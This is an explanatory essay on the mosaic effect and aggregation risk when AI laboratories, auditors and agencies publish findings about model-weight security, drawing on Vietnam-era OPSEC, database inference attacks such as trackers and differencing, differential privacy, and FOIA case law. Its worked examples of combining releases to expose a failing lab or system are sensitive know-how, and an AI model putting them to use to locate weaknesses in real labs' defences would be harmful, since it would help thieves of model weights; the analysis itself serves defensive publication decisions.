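# The mosaic effect and aggregation risk in releasing security findings

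## How harmless disclosures can add up to a security risk

The mosaic effect occurs when separate pieces of information, once combined, reveal something that none of them reveals alone. The idea comes from intelligence work, where analysts piece together other people's secrets from scraps and try to stop others from doing the same to them. US agencies now rely on it when they classify records or refuse to release them. It has also become a problem for companies that build the most capable AI models, because governments and the public want evidence that thieves cannot copy those models, but thieves can also read any evidence the companies publish.

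### The Purple Dragon survey

By the summer of 1966, American aircraft had been bombing Viet Cong and North Vietnamese forces for over a year, with less effect than commanders expected. Ground sweeps of the target areas kept finding light enemy losses. *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a formerly top-secret history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, describes what the agency's analysts had noticed. Some short messages on a radio network serving Chinese forces in North Vietnam matched 80 to 90 percent of the fighter-bomber raids on at least the northeast of the country, and they stopped when the bombing paused in the winter of 1965–66. In 1966, North Vietnamese stations also broadcast warnings of 34 percent of B-52 strikes in the South, on average eight and a half hours ahead.

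American officers doubted that the enemy could read their best ciphers, or had enough spies to learn of every operation in advance. The most likely remaining explanation was that US forces were inadvertently revealing their own operations. *Remembering the Lessons of the Vietnam War*, Maneki's article for NSA's in-house journal, records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised an investigation under the cover name Purple Dragon, which ran from December 1966 to April 1967. The teams followed each kind of mission from planning to return and asked at every step what an enemy could see. They paid particular attention to details that looked too small to matter.

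Many observable signs preceded B-52 strikes flown from Guam. The bombers passed through civil air traffic zones, and international aviation rules required a flight plan for each crossing, which the traffic centres then broadcast as a notice to other pilots. According to an NSA history reposted by Station HYPO, a blog on naval codebreaking, the notices from Manila and Saigon gave the route, the reserved altitudes and the expected time of arrival at the refuelling point, hours before the strike. An earlier study of the Guam flights had found that weather planes took off about twenty hours before the bombers, and that supply staff chatted over open radio an hour before launch. The US command in Saigon also warned villagers in the target area.

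Those notices were meant to prevent collisions and the warnings to get civilians out of the way. The people who issued them had not been careless with a secret.

A captured North Vietnamese lieutenant colonel listed the signs he looked for before American ground operations: movements of troops and supplies, unfamiliar units, certain reconnaissance aircraft, heavier patrols, and more radio traffic. He added that the Americans left fairly regular intervals between operations in any one area, so he could estimate how likely another was from the time since the last one.

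The Strategic Air Command, which ran the B-52s, cut much of the content from the notices and held back the rest until closer to takeoff. By April 1967, the two North Vietnamese stations that NSA had identified were warning of only 5 percent of strikes, with less than half an hour's notice on average. It is hard to say how much of this large drop came from changing the notices, since several other practices changed in the same months and the count covers only two stations. Such gains also did not last. NSA found that an enemy who lost one source would search until he found another, and the signs of foreknowledge would return.

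### What the mosaic effect is, and what it isn't

Some intelligence comes from ordinary leaks rather than from combining harmless disclosures. By 1969 the US Pacific Command estimated that at least 4,000 people in South Vietnam were intercepting and analysing allied communications for the enemy, mostly by listening to unencrypted speech. American units broadcast "Heavy Artillery" warnings to keep their own side clear of B-52 strikes, and these gave the target's coordinates and the time of the bombing. A listener did not need to combine a warning with anything else, so agencies can justify protecting such information without a mosaic argument.

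The notice to pilots is different because a route and a refuelling time do not identify a target on their own. But someone who had also seen reconnaissance planes over a particular district, and knew that a weather flight had gone out the day before, could make a decent guess at the target. Operations security (OPSEC), the method that grew out of Purple Dragon, calls such items indicators. *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a guide from the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, which helped US agencies apply the method, defines them as detectable activities and bits of data that an adversary can combine into sensitive information. Most are unclassified, and the easiest to get at come from support work such as budgeting, logistics and maintenance, where traditional security programmes may never look for them.

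Aggregation risk is the chance that releasing another item will cause harm through the mosaic effect. An item's risk depends on the circumstances. The same notice would carry hardly any risk if it were issued for a training flight in peacetime, and more if it were issued in a week when the enemy had already spotted the weather plane. So nobody can assess a document's aggregation risk without knowing what other information is available and who is collecting it.

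The investigators also found limits to the idea. They considered asking for changes to the refuelling communications of the fighter-bombers that raided the North, but decided against it because enemy radar would detect the aircraft anyway. The change would have complicated refuelling and gained very little time. In present-day terms, the communications carried little added risk, which is the harm a disclosure makes possible beyond what the attacker could already do or learn. Survey teams became less disciplined after the war. Many had no particular enemy in mind, which can make almost any fact look like a missing piece, and they began logging every possible lapse without asking whether anyone could exploit it or would want to.

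Reading a scattered public record takes much less labour than it used to, because language models can go through filings, job adverts and conference talks. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) tested how much such reading reveals, using sixteen invented firms, each with a set of public documents and private facts that the documents might or might not give away. Six readers, four of them language models, tried to answer 128 questions about the firms. For 56 of the questions, no reader ever gave the right answer. Much of the apparent success was guesswork, since giving the most common answer every time would have been correct in 479 of the 1,842 cases that could be scored.

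Al Ameen therefore splits a reader's score into parts:

score = L × R + G

Here L is the share of questions whose answer the public record supports, R is the share of those supported questions that the reader gets right, and G is the share of all questions that the reader gets right by luck. Better language models raise R but not L, which depends on what people have published. The firms are synthetic and the questions are about business matters such as finances and hiring, so the numbers don't measure how much a real security record reveals. The distinction is still useful because a decision to publish or withhold affects L, while the claim that "AI can now piece anything together" is about R.

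The term "mosaic theory" is also used in two other fields. In Fourth Amendment law, it concerns whether prolonged surveillance amounts to a search. In investment analysis, it concerns whether an analyst may trade on a conclusion drawn from public facts and immaterial nonpublic ones.

### Model weights and findings about their security

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. The weights of the largest systems cost an enormous amount in computing to produce, yet they fit on storage hardware that a person could carry. A thief escapes the controls that the developer applies on its own servers, such as monitoring users and cutting off accounts, and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. Weight security means protecting model weights against theft.

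The usual scale for rating security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. It defines five levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 should hold against amateurs, level 2 against opportunistic attempts by professionals, and level 3 against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should hold against routine operations by the leading state cyber services, and level 5 against the top-priority operations of the best of those services.

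A security level summarizes a laboratory's defenses for attackers as well as customers. If a laboratory announces that it has reached level 3 and no higher, customers learn that criminal gangs would probably fail to break in, but a foreign intelligence service also learns that it would probably succeed.

An announcement like that is a security finding if it is based on a test or an audit. A security finding is a conclusion from a test, audit or incident about how well a system is protected. A general assurance, such as a company's promise that it has strong safeguards and takes security seriously, is not based on a test, and no later event could clearly refute it, so it is nearly useless to attackers and everyone else. A technical vulnerability report, at the other extreme, identifies a specific flaw and often the steps to reproduce it, so that the owner can repair it. Researchers commonly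 send the report to the owner privately and publish it only after a fix exists.

Findings cover the wide range between general assurances and vulnerability reports. An auditor might report, for example, that outside testers who started with an ordinary employee's access failed to copy any weights in four weeks, or that staff had not yet fixed two of last year's weaknesses. Neither statement gives an attacker instructions, but each narrows down where to look, and the second includes a date and a comparison to an earlier report. The mosaic effect is mainly a concern for findings like these, because a general assurance contains little to combine with other information and a vulnerability report is dangerous on its own.

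### How the Freedom of Information Act works

Laboratories and auditors choose to publish some findings. Others are in government files, which are subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Since the 1960s, this law has let anyone, American or not, request records from a US federal agency without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless it can show that they fall under one of nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 material protected by another statute, Exemption 4 trade secrets and confidential business information, and Exemption 7 certain law enforcement records. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate and redact the rest. A requester can appeal a refusal within the agency and then sue, and the agency must justify the refusal in court.

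FOIA does not apply to private companies, so it covers a laboratory's audit report only once a federal agency has a copy, for instance because a regulator asked for one. An agency makes the mosaic argument when it contends that a record, harmless by itself, would reveal something sensitive to an adversary who combined it with other information, or that a compilation of individually unclassified items should be classified as a whole. Courts have their own tests for when to accept this argument.

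NSA's redacted history of Purple Dragon shows how hard it is to remove a finding completely. In one chapter, on the reconnaissance drones that the Air Force flew over North Vietnam, the censors removed most of what the investigators had found. They left in the remedy, which was to set up, within a week, a secure teletype link for drone traffic between the air bases at Bien Hoa and Da Nang. A reader can work out fairly well from this where the leak had been.

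The account on Station HYPO confirms this. Encrypted messages passed from Bien Hoa to Da Nang before every drone mission, and the investigators predicted eighteen of twenty-four missions from the pattern of that traffic, without needing to read the messages. The Air Force's drone recovery rate rose from 35 percent to 70 percent after it secured the link. Decades later, the two texts do no damage together, but a similar pair of releases about a system still in use might.

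### Why regular evidence is a problem

If someone stole a dangerous model from a laboratory, much of the harm would fall on people outside it, who cannot inspect the laboratory's defences. A reassuring audit soon goes out of date because staff leave, systems change and attackers improve, so outsiders want regular evidence that is specific enough that it could turn out to be false. But regular, specific evidence also helps attackers. Reports with a fixed schedule and fixed headings are easy to compare, and each release adds to a record that attackers also read. During the Vietnam War, American tanker aircraft kept to the same habits throughout, and NSA's historians judged them the most vulnerable part of the raids on the North.

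Withholding information can also harm the people who rely on it. When Purple Dragon identified the warnings to villagers as a leak, the US command stopped giving them and declared certain areas free-fire zones, where troops could generally shoot without seeking further clearance. The enemy lost one source of information and found others, but the villagers had no other source. Similarly, a laboratory that stops publishing findings about its weight security deprives outsiders of information, and how much a capable attacker loses depends on what that attacker can learn elsewhere.

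## The ways separate statements combine

An attacker can combine published statements from a laboratory, its auditors and its regulators in at least five ways. The differences matter to anyone who reviews a statement before release, because a check that catches one kind of combination can miss another.

Partial clues may accumulate, each making a conclusion somewhat more likely. In joint revelation, two items are informative only together. Linkage joins a release to a record from another source, such as a job advert. Differencing compares two releases to learn what changed or what somebody left out. Inference from silence draws a conclusion from a statement that is missing, late or withdrawn. These categories overlap because accumulation and joint revelation describe how information combines, while linkage, differencing and silence describe where the additional information comes from.

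### Clues that accumulate and clues that only work together

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a laboratory keeps an unencrypted backup of its weights. The attacker then finds three signs of one, each three times as likely to appear if the backup exists as if it doesn't. The odds start at 1 to 9 and triple with each sign, so the probability rises to 25 percent, then 50, then 75. Any one of the signs alone would have raised it only to 25 percent.

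This arithmetic works only if the signs are independent of one another, both when the backup exists and when it doesn't. Three news stories that repeat one press release count as one sign. Al Ameen's software for reading a firm's public record therefore groups republished announcements and counts each group once. An agency that counts an adversary's pieces of information without checking how many repeat each other will overestimate what the adversary knows.

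Mutual information gives a way to measure such clues. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. In symbols:

I(X; S) = H(S) − H(S | X)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about a secret S before someone learns X, and H(S | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. If X and S are independent, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero.

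The clearest case of joint revelation uses two independent fair coin tosses, A and B, each recorded as 0 or 1. The secret is A XOR B ("exclusive or"), which is 0 when the tosses match and 1 when they differ.

| A | B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Someone who learns that A is 0 can rule out the bottom two rows, but the secret is 0 in one of the remaining rows and 1 in the other, so both values are still equally likely. A and B each give 0 bits of information about the secret on their own, but together they give 1 bit, which is enough to determine it.

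Two ordinary documents can together identify a failed system that neither identifies alone. Suppose an auditor tests eight of a laboratory's systems, numbers them at random, and reports that only number 6 failed. Readers of the report can't tell which system that is. A year later, a contractor shows a conference a diagram with the same numbers next to the systems' real names. The diagram contains no test results, but anyone with both documents can work out which system failed. They have gained 3 bits of information, since picking one of eight equally likely options takes three yes-or-no answers.

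A reviewer who looked at accumulating clues one at a time would at least notice that each of them reveals something. The same reviewer would find nothing wrong with the audit report or the diagram. The loss appears only when the later document comes out, and it would have appeared just the same if they had come out in the opposite order. Information theory keeps track of this with a rule for adding items one after another:

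I(A, B; S) = I(A; S) + I(B; S | A)

The last term is what B adds for someone who already knows A. For the coin tosses, the sum is 0 + 1. A document's aggregation risk therefore depends on what is already public.

Joint revelation is the purest form of the mosaic effect. It is also the easiest to abuse as an argument for withholding a finding, because nothing in the document itself shows the danger. A reviewer can test the claim by asking what other information the document would have to be combined with, and whether an adversary plausibly has it.

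Mutual information also has limits as a measure of risk. It counts a bit about whether the backup is encrypted the same as a bit about whether the canteen opens on Sundays. Calculating it also requires probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for a real laboratory's secrets. Mutual information is therefore better for telling the mechanisms apart than for scoring documents.

### Records from elsewhere and earlier versions

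Linkage can occur even when the person releasing a document makes no mistake. An auditor might report in a summary that a laboratory has not finished replacing the system that controls staff access to its weights, but withhold the product's name. Around the same time, the laboratory's recruiters might advertise for an engineer to move user accounts off a named product. An attacker who reads both has a good idea of which product's flaws to study. The auditor and the recruiters may never have seen each other's text.

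Al Ameen describes a public footprint as something that many people write for many purposes and no one reads as a whole. A company can reword its own pages, but it controls only part of the footprint.

The outside record can also be something that one reader knows privately. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), point out that a total for a group of two can be sensitive, because anyone who knows one of the values can subtract it to get the other. Each member of the pair can do this. If an auditor published the combined number of serious weaknesses at two laboratories, the public would learn little about either one, but each laboratory could work out the other's exact number.

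Differencing also uses subtraction. Denning and Schlorer give the example of an engineering department with one female professor. If the department releases the total salary of all its professors and the total salary of the men, anyone can subtract the second from the first to get her salary, even though neither total identifies her.

Separate announcements of security findings can together reveal a result that none of them states. Suppose an auditor announces that "4 of 5 labs met the standard". Lab E then leaves the scheme, and the next announcement is that "4 of 4 labs met the standard". The auditor has never named the lab that failed, but a reader who compares the two announcements will conclude that it was Lab E.

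This inference is valid only if no other lab's result changed between the two tests. If the four remaining labs had the same results both times, they all met the standard at the start, and E must have been the exception. But Lab B may have failed the first test, fixed the problem and passed the next one, while E met the standard all along and left over the fees. The auditor must also have kept the same standard, since an easier one could let B pass without fixing anything.

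We can work out how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. Let r be the chance that a failing lab fixes its problem before the next announcement. Suppose also that each of the five was equally likely to have failed, that labs which passed keep passing, and that E's departure had nothing to do with its result. Then:

chance that E had failed = 1 / (1 + 4r)

If repairs never happen, r is 0 and the reader can be certain that Lab E failed. If a quarter of failing labs fix the problem in time, the chance is 50 percent. If all of them do, it falls to 20 percent, where the reader started. Announcements a month apart would expose Lab E much more than announcements two years apart, because they leave less time for repairs. In practice, a lab that fails is probably more likely to leave, which makes the inference stronger than the formula suggests.

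### What database researchers proved

Computer scientists studied these problems closely from the 1970s, because hospitals and census agencies wanted databases that would answer questions about groups while hiding individuals. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, distinguish access controls, which determine who may read which data, from inference controls, which prevent people from deducing confidential facts by correlating the answers to permitted questions. Even sophisticated access controls do not prevent such deductions. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton complained in *Secure Databases* (1979) that these controls have "no notion of a history of information already given out".

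An obvious inference control is to refuse any question that matches too few people. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that users can almost always get around it. Their example is a table listing the salaries and political donations of twelve employees at a fictional university college. One employee, Dodd, is the only female professor of computer science. The database refuses questions that match fewer than two people or more than ten. Without the upper limit, someone could get Dodd's figures by subtracting the total for everybody else from the total for all twelve.

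The attacker asks for the total salary of the five women, which is $90,000, and then for the total salary of the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The database answers both questions because both groups are big enough. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The second question is a tracker, a permitted question that lets someone calculate the answer to a forbidden one.

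An attacker who works this way has to know something about Dodd already and needs a new tracker for each new target. Denning and colleagues then described a general tracker, which works for everybody in the database. In this example, the category "men" can serve as the general tracker. The attacker asks for the total salary of the men ($104,000) and of the women ($90,000), which add up to $194,000 for the whole college. The attacker then asks for the total salary of everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), and of everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). These last two totals add up to $209,000 and include Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the college total leaves her salary of $15,000.

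Suppose a database of n people refuses questions about groups smaller than k or larger than n − k. Any category that matches between 2k and n − 2k people is then a general tracker, which lets an attacker answer any forbidden question by asking at most six permitted ones. Denning and colleagues found that nearly all databases have such a category and that it is usually easy to find. A much stricter minimum size would make the database useless for statistics and still would not protect individual records.

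A laboratory that publishes only totals because it thinks they are harmless is relying on the protection that trackers defeat. It is safer than a database in one respect, because attackers can't normally choose which totals it publishes. But journalists, legislators and people who file FOIA requests can choose their questions. The tracker analysis also assumes that nobody updates the records during the attack. The inference about Lab E depends on the same assumption, which is much more likely to hold for a database during one afternoon than for a laboratory between two annual reports.

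It is hard to prove that a set of releases is safe. According to Denning and Schlorer, proving that nobody can deduce a hidden figure exactly requires showing that at least one other version of the data would fit everything already released. This problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. They call a control memoryless if it judges each new release without a record of the earlier ones. A press office uses a memoryless control if it checks this month's statement for sensitive content without a record of what the company and its auditors have already published.

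Publishing approximate figures instead of withholding them protects the underlying data only if the errors are large enough. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how large the errors must be when an attacker can ask many questions. They considered a database that holds one secret bit about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. A curator reports roughly how many people in any chosen group have the disease. If the errors are all much smaller than the square root of n, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can reconstruct almost the entire database.

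The attacker searches for an assignment of secrets that matches every answer to within the permitted error. An assignment that was wrong about many people would almost certainly conflict with at least one answer, so any assignment that matches them all should be nearly right. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so as a rough guide, errors of a few people per answer would protect hardly anyone. The attack needs more answers than there are people in the database, so a laboratory that makes a dozen vague statements a year is not exposed to it in that form. But the theorem shows that statements that are vague individually do not necessarily stay vague in combination.

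In 2006, Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith proposed a definition of privacy that limits this kind of loss. Under differential privacy, a curator adds random noise so that no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one version of a person's record as with any other. The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss, and at ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.11. The guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows, so it covers linkage with outside records.

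Differential privacy also has a composition rule, under which privacy losses add across releases. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 have a total loss of at most 1, so a combined result can be up to 2.72 times as likely under one version of the record as under another. A curator can set a total privacy budget in advance and stop releasing results when it is used up.

The rule requires fresh noise for each release. Suppose a curator wants to protect a secret bit S. The curator tosses a fair coin, publishes the result A, and then publishes S XOR A. Each release has a privacy loss of zero because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is. But because both use the same toss, together they reveal S, even though their privacy losses add up to zero. The shared numbering in the auditor's report and the contractor's diagram had the same effect as the reused coin toss.

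Laboratories cannot simply adopt differential privacy, because it hides any one member of a population, and these findings describe a single laboratory. A hospital can publish a useful infection rate that would hardly change if any one patient had been healthy, but a finding about a laboratory's security is useful only if it depends on how secure that laboratory is.

Suppose an auditor had to report whether one laboratory met a standard, under the guarantee with ε = 0.1. The auditor could give the true answer at most 52.5 percent of the time and would have to give the false one otherwise. Even at ε = 1, the report would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Pooling a few laboratories barely helps, because the usual method of adding noise to a count has an average error of 1/ε. For a group of five laboratories at ε = 0.1, the average error would be ten laboratories.

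Differential privacy can still protect the people inside a laboratory. If 3,000 employees receive a fake phishing email as a test, the laboratory could publish the share who clicked on it without exposing any of them. But an attacker planning a phishing campaign wants to know that share, and differential privacy is designed to publish it accurately. The accounting from this research also applies here, since the publisher has to keep track of earlier releases and judge new ones together with them.

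### Drawing conclusions from silence

A missing statement is evidence only when readers know what would normally have appeared. Suppose a laboratory's security report is due every January, and it is late 5 percent of the time when results are good and 80 percent of the time when they are bad. A late report is then sixteen times as likely after bad results as after good ones. A reader who had put the chance of bad results at 10 percent should raise it to 64 percent when January passes without a report.

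If the laboratory were instead disorganised, and late half the time after good results and 60 percent of the time after bad ones, the same silence would raise the reader's estimate from 10 percent to only about 12. So the punctual laboratory, which outsiders have more reason to trust, reveals far more when it misses a date. Al Ameen's method for reducing what a public record reveals accounts for this by letting a company delete a fact only if it can explain why readers won't treat the gap as a signal.

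In May 2026, the US Commerce Department gave a real example of a silence that people could try to interpret. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's standards institute, NIST, tests AI models for security risks. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models before release. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not seen.

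Six days later the page was gone. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the link led to an error message on Monday afternoon and later to CAISI's website. The reason was unclear, and neither the department nor the White House immediately replied to Reuters' questions.

There were several possible explanations for the page's removal. The agreements might have fallen through. Someone might have decided that the page revealed too much, since it mentioned that developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. Officials elsewhere in the government might have objected to CAISI's role. Or the web team might have made a mistake, although the redirect is slight evidence against that, because somebody presumably set it up on purpose. Any of these could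 have led to the same error message, so a reader had little reason to prefer one explanation based on the removal alone.

Differencing didn't help much either, because the department had taken down the whole page. If it had deleted only the sentence about reduced safeguards, a reader with a saved copy could have compared the two versions and seen which sentence the department considered sensitive.

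Later reporting narrowed the possible reasons for the page's removal. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way dispute over who should evaluate AI models, between the Commerce Department, national security officials who favoured the intelligence agencies, and aides who opposed regulation. CAISI's staff had been told to take the page down but not why. In June, a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI.

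This is the best explanation so far, and it has little to do with anything an attacker could use. But it rests on unnamed sources, and it explains the timing better than the motive, since an unfinished order need not have conflicted with a page about voluntary agreements. The June report also described CAISI as still evaluating models internally, so anyone who had concluded in May that the government had stopped testing would have been wrong.

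Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, said CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been reporting informally to a White House office.

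If CAISI had kept publishing assessments of most new models but skipped one, readers would have wondered what was wrong with that model. When it publishes no assessments, neither attackers nor the public can learn anything about a particular model from the absence of a report.

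## The mosaic argument in classification and freedom of information law

When a US agency makes the mosaic argument about a compilation, it must meet the fairly strict conditions of a written rule. Judges have worked out the law on single records case by case, and most have been much more lenient.

### The compilation rule

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules that US agencies use to classify information. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

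A folder of forty press reports about the same software flaw would not qualify, because the collection reveals nothing that the separate reports don't. The auditor's report and the contractor's diagram in the earlier example probably would, because only someone with both knows which system failed. If the report had named the system in a footnote, the diagram would add nothing, and an agency would have to justify classifying the report itself. NASA's regulation, *Compilation*, defines a compilation as an aggregate of existing unclassified items, so a new assessment that an analyst writes from public sources is not a compilation.

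The association must then pass the same tests as any other secret. The government must own, control or have produced it. It must belong to one of eight categories, one of which covers vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure "relating to the national security". An official with the authority to classify must also decide that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official could argue that the vulnerabilities category covers the network holding a leading laboratory's model weights, but the order doesn't mention privately owned AI models.

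An agency can classify a compilation only if the government controls it, so a journalist who finds the same documents in public places can draw the same conclusion without taking anything from the government. Classifying a compilation therefore works best when the items are scattered and hard to collect, and language models are making them easier to collect.

Obama's order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. But under the order, this rule creates no rights that a court can enforce, so someone who sues for a record can't win just by showing such doubt.

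These rules were still in force in late summer 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from 18 September, objects that executive orders still govern almost all classification, and it links to this one. A 28 July copy of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still tied the implementing rules to section 1.7.

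Section 1.7(e) doesn't cover a single record that becomes revealing only when combined with information from outside the agency's files. An earlier order let officials classify information that would cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information". Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, notes that the current order dropped this phrase and that courts accept the mosaic argument anyway. Courts have some reason to accept it, because the expected damage from a release depends on what an adversary already knows. But an agency that withholds records one at a time doesn't have to meet Section 1.7(e)'s conditions for compilations.

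### How judges came to accept the argument

Victor Marchetti joined the CIA in 1955 and signed a promise not to reveal classified information without permission. He resigned in 1969, and in March 1972 he sent an article about his work to *Esquire* and six other publishers. The CIA's *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law* recounts how the agency obtained a permanent injunction to enforce his promise. Marchetti argued that the First Amendment forbids the government from stopping publication in advance.

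Marchetti lost in the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972). The appeal judges held him to his agreement but limited the injunction to classified information that had not already become public. The CIA had to show only that he had signed the agreement and that the information was classified, not that there was good reason to classify it. Chief Judge Haynsworth reasoned that a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone who knows the wider context, and that judges don't know enough about intelligence to tell. He used the mosaic effect to justify judges not examining the facts, and he didn't need to identify any mosaic. Three years later, in *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby*, a dispute over a book that Marchetti had co-written, Haynsworth told courts to presume that officials had classified information properly.

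The D.C. Circuit considered a more specific argument in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over NSA programmes that intercepted international messages. The agency had used watchlists that included about 1,200 Americans, and the plaintiffs wanted to know whether it had acquired their messages. The government claimed the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit when a department head formally invokes it and the court finds a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security.

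Much about the programmes was already public. The trial judge thought so much had come out about one of them, Shamrock, that the privilege no longer covered it. The appeal judges disagreed because the public still didn't know whose messages NSA had acquired. A plaintiff would know which messages she had sent abroad, over which circuits and to whom. If NSA confirmed that it had them, her foreign correspondents would learn that it was probably watching that route, and if NSA denied it, they might conclude that the route was safe. The risk comes from linking NSA's answer with information that one party holds privately. This is a good argument that a judge can follow without any training in intelligence.

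Robb (1978), who wrote the court's opinion, then argued more broadly that foreign intelligence in an age of computers is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work, and that courts owed the government's claims the "utmost deference". Without the evidence, the plaintiffs could not prove that NSA had intercepted their communications. Judge Bazelon objected in the D.C. Circuit's *On Petition for Rehearing En Banc* that his colleagues had neither weighed the interest in disclosure nor assessed the government's claim for themselves. Later judges applied the "utmost deference" standard to other information that looked innocuous.

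Congress intended judges to have a larger role than this in FOIA cases. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *EPA v. Mink* that judges could not review whether officials had properly classified a record. Congress amended FOIA the next year, over President Ford's veto, to have judges decide for themselves whether records "are in fact properly classified" and to let them read the records in private (in camera review). It also rejected a proposal that would have required judges to uphold any classification with a reasonable basis.

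But the committee that settled the final text expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement, because agencies have "unique insights" into the harm a release might cause. Schulhofer argues in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* that most judges have in effect adopted the reasonable-basis test that Congress rejected. An agency normally wins if its statement is reasonably specific and sounds logical or plausible, and nothing in the record contradicts it or suggests bad faith.

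The mosaic argument makes that standard easier to meet. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the requester wanted to know how much the CIA had paid in legal fees. The court saw no obvious way for the amounts to endanger anyone, but reasoned that, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, they might help someone with "other small leads" identify a covert transaction. The CIA did not have to say what the other leads were. According to Schulhofer, mosaic arguments multiplied after this decision. A court later accepted one for withholding the CIA's total 1947 budget.

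The Supreme Court took up the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters wanted the names of the institutions and researchers who had worked on MKULTRA, a secret CIA programme on controlling human behaviour that had tested drugs on people without their knowledge. The CIA named the institutions that consented to disclosure but withheld the names of the other institutions and the researchers. It relied on Exemption 3 and a 1947 statute that required the Director of Central Intelligence to protect "intelligence sources and methods". It therefore had to show only that the researchers were intelligence sources, not that their names were properly classified.

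A lower court had protected only sources that would not have helped the CIA without a promise of confidentiality. The Supreme Court found no such limit in the statute. It also let the CIA withhold the names of institutions, because an observer who knew where the research had taken place might work out who had done it. This is plausible, especially for a small department with one expert in the field. But the Court did not require the CIA to show, for each institution, that an observer could identify the researchers, and it said that the Director's judgments deserved "great deference".

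After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government detained more than a thousand people. Civil liberties groups asked for their names, their lawyers' names, the dates and places of their arrest and detention, and the reasons for holding them. The trial judge ordered the release of the detainees' and lawyers' names. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that the government could withhold all the requested information.

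The government relied on Exemption 7(A), which covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings. Counterterrorism officials said in sworn statements that terrorists could use a complete list of detainees to work out which members of a group the government had found and which it had missed, and could then change their plans or feed investigators false information. The plaintiffs pointed out that detainees could already tell people about their arrests. The majority answered that scattered disclosures are less useful than a complete official list, and it accepted the officials' prediction because it considered judges poorly placed to second-guess it.

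Judge Tatel dissented. He accepted that some of the information might be dangerous, but thought the government had not explained why all of it was. Many of the detainees turned out to have no connection with terrorism, and it is unclear what a terrorist group would learn from the name of one held for overstaying a visa. He would have required the government to justify withholding for reasonably defined groups of detainees. In a passage Schulhofer quotes, Tatel warned that this kind of reasoning would greatly diminish the judiciary's role, and perhaps eliminate it.

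The majority's point about complete lists is right in principle, because readers can infer something from a name's absence from a complete list but not from its absence from a few newspaper interviews. But the same point could have supported a narrower release, such as the names of people whom investigators had already cleared. The Department of Justice's 2009 FOIA guide also cites the decision as authority for deference over classified records, although the case was about the law enforcement exemption.

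### Where courts have set limits

The government has had to justify secrecy more fully when the Constitution protects public access. Ten days after the September 11 attacks, the chief immigration judge closed all deportation hearings that the government labelled "special interest" cases. Newspapers sued after officials shut them out of the hearings of Rabih Haddad, who had helped found an Islamic charity and overstayed his visa. The government argued that terrorists could combine details from many such hearings to learn how investigators worked.

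In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the public has a First Amendment right to attend deportation hearings. The government therefore had to show that closure served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. The court accepted that preventing terrorism was such an interest, but it saw no reason why immigration judges could not decide case by case whether to close a hearing or part of one. The government had also left Haddad and his lawyers free to tell people what happened inside, so the closure did not keep the information from spreading. The judges worried that the mosaic argument could justify secrecy in anything remotely connected with national security.

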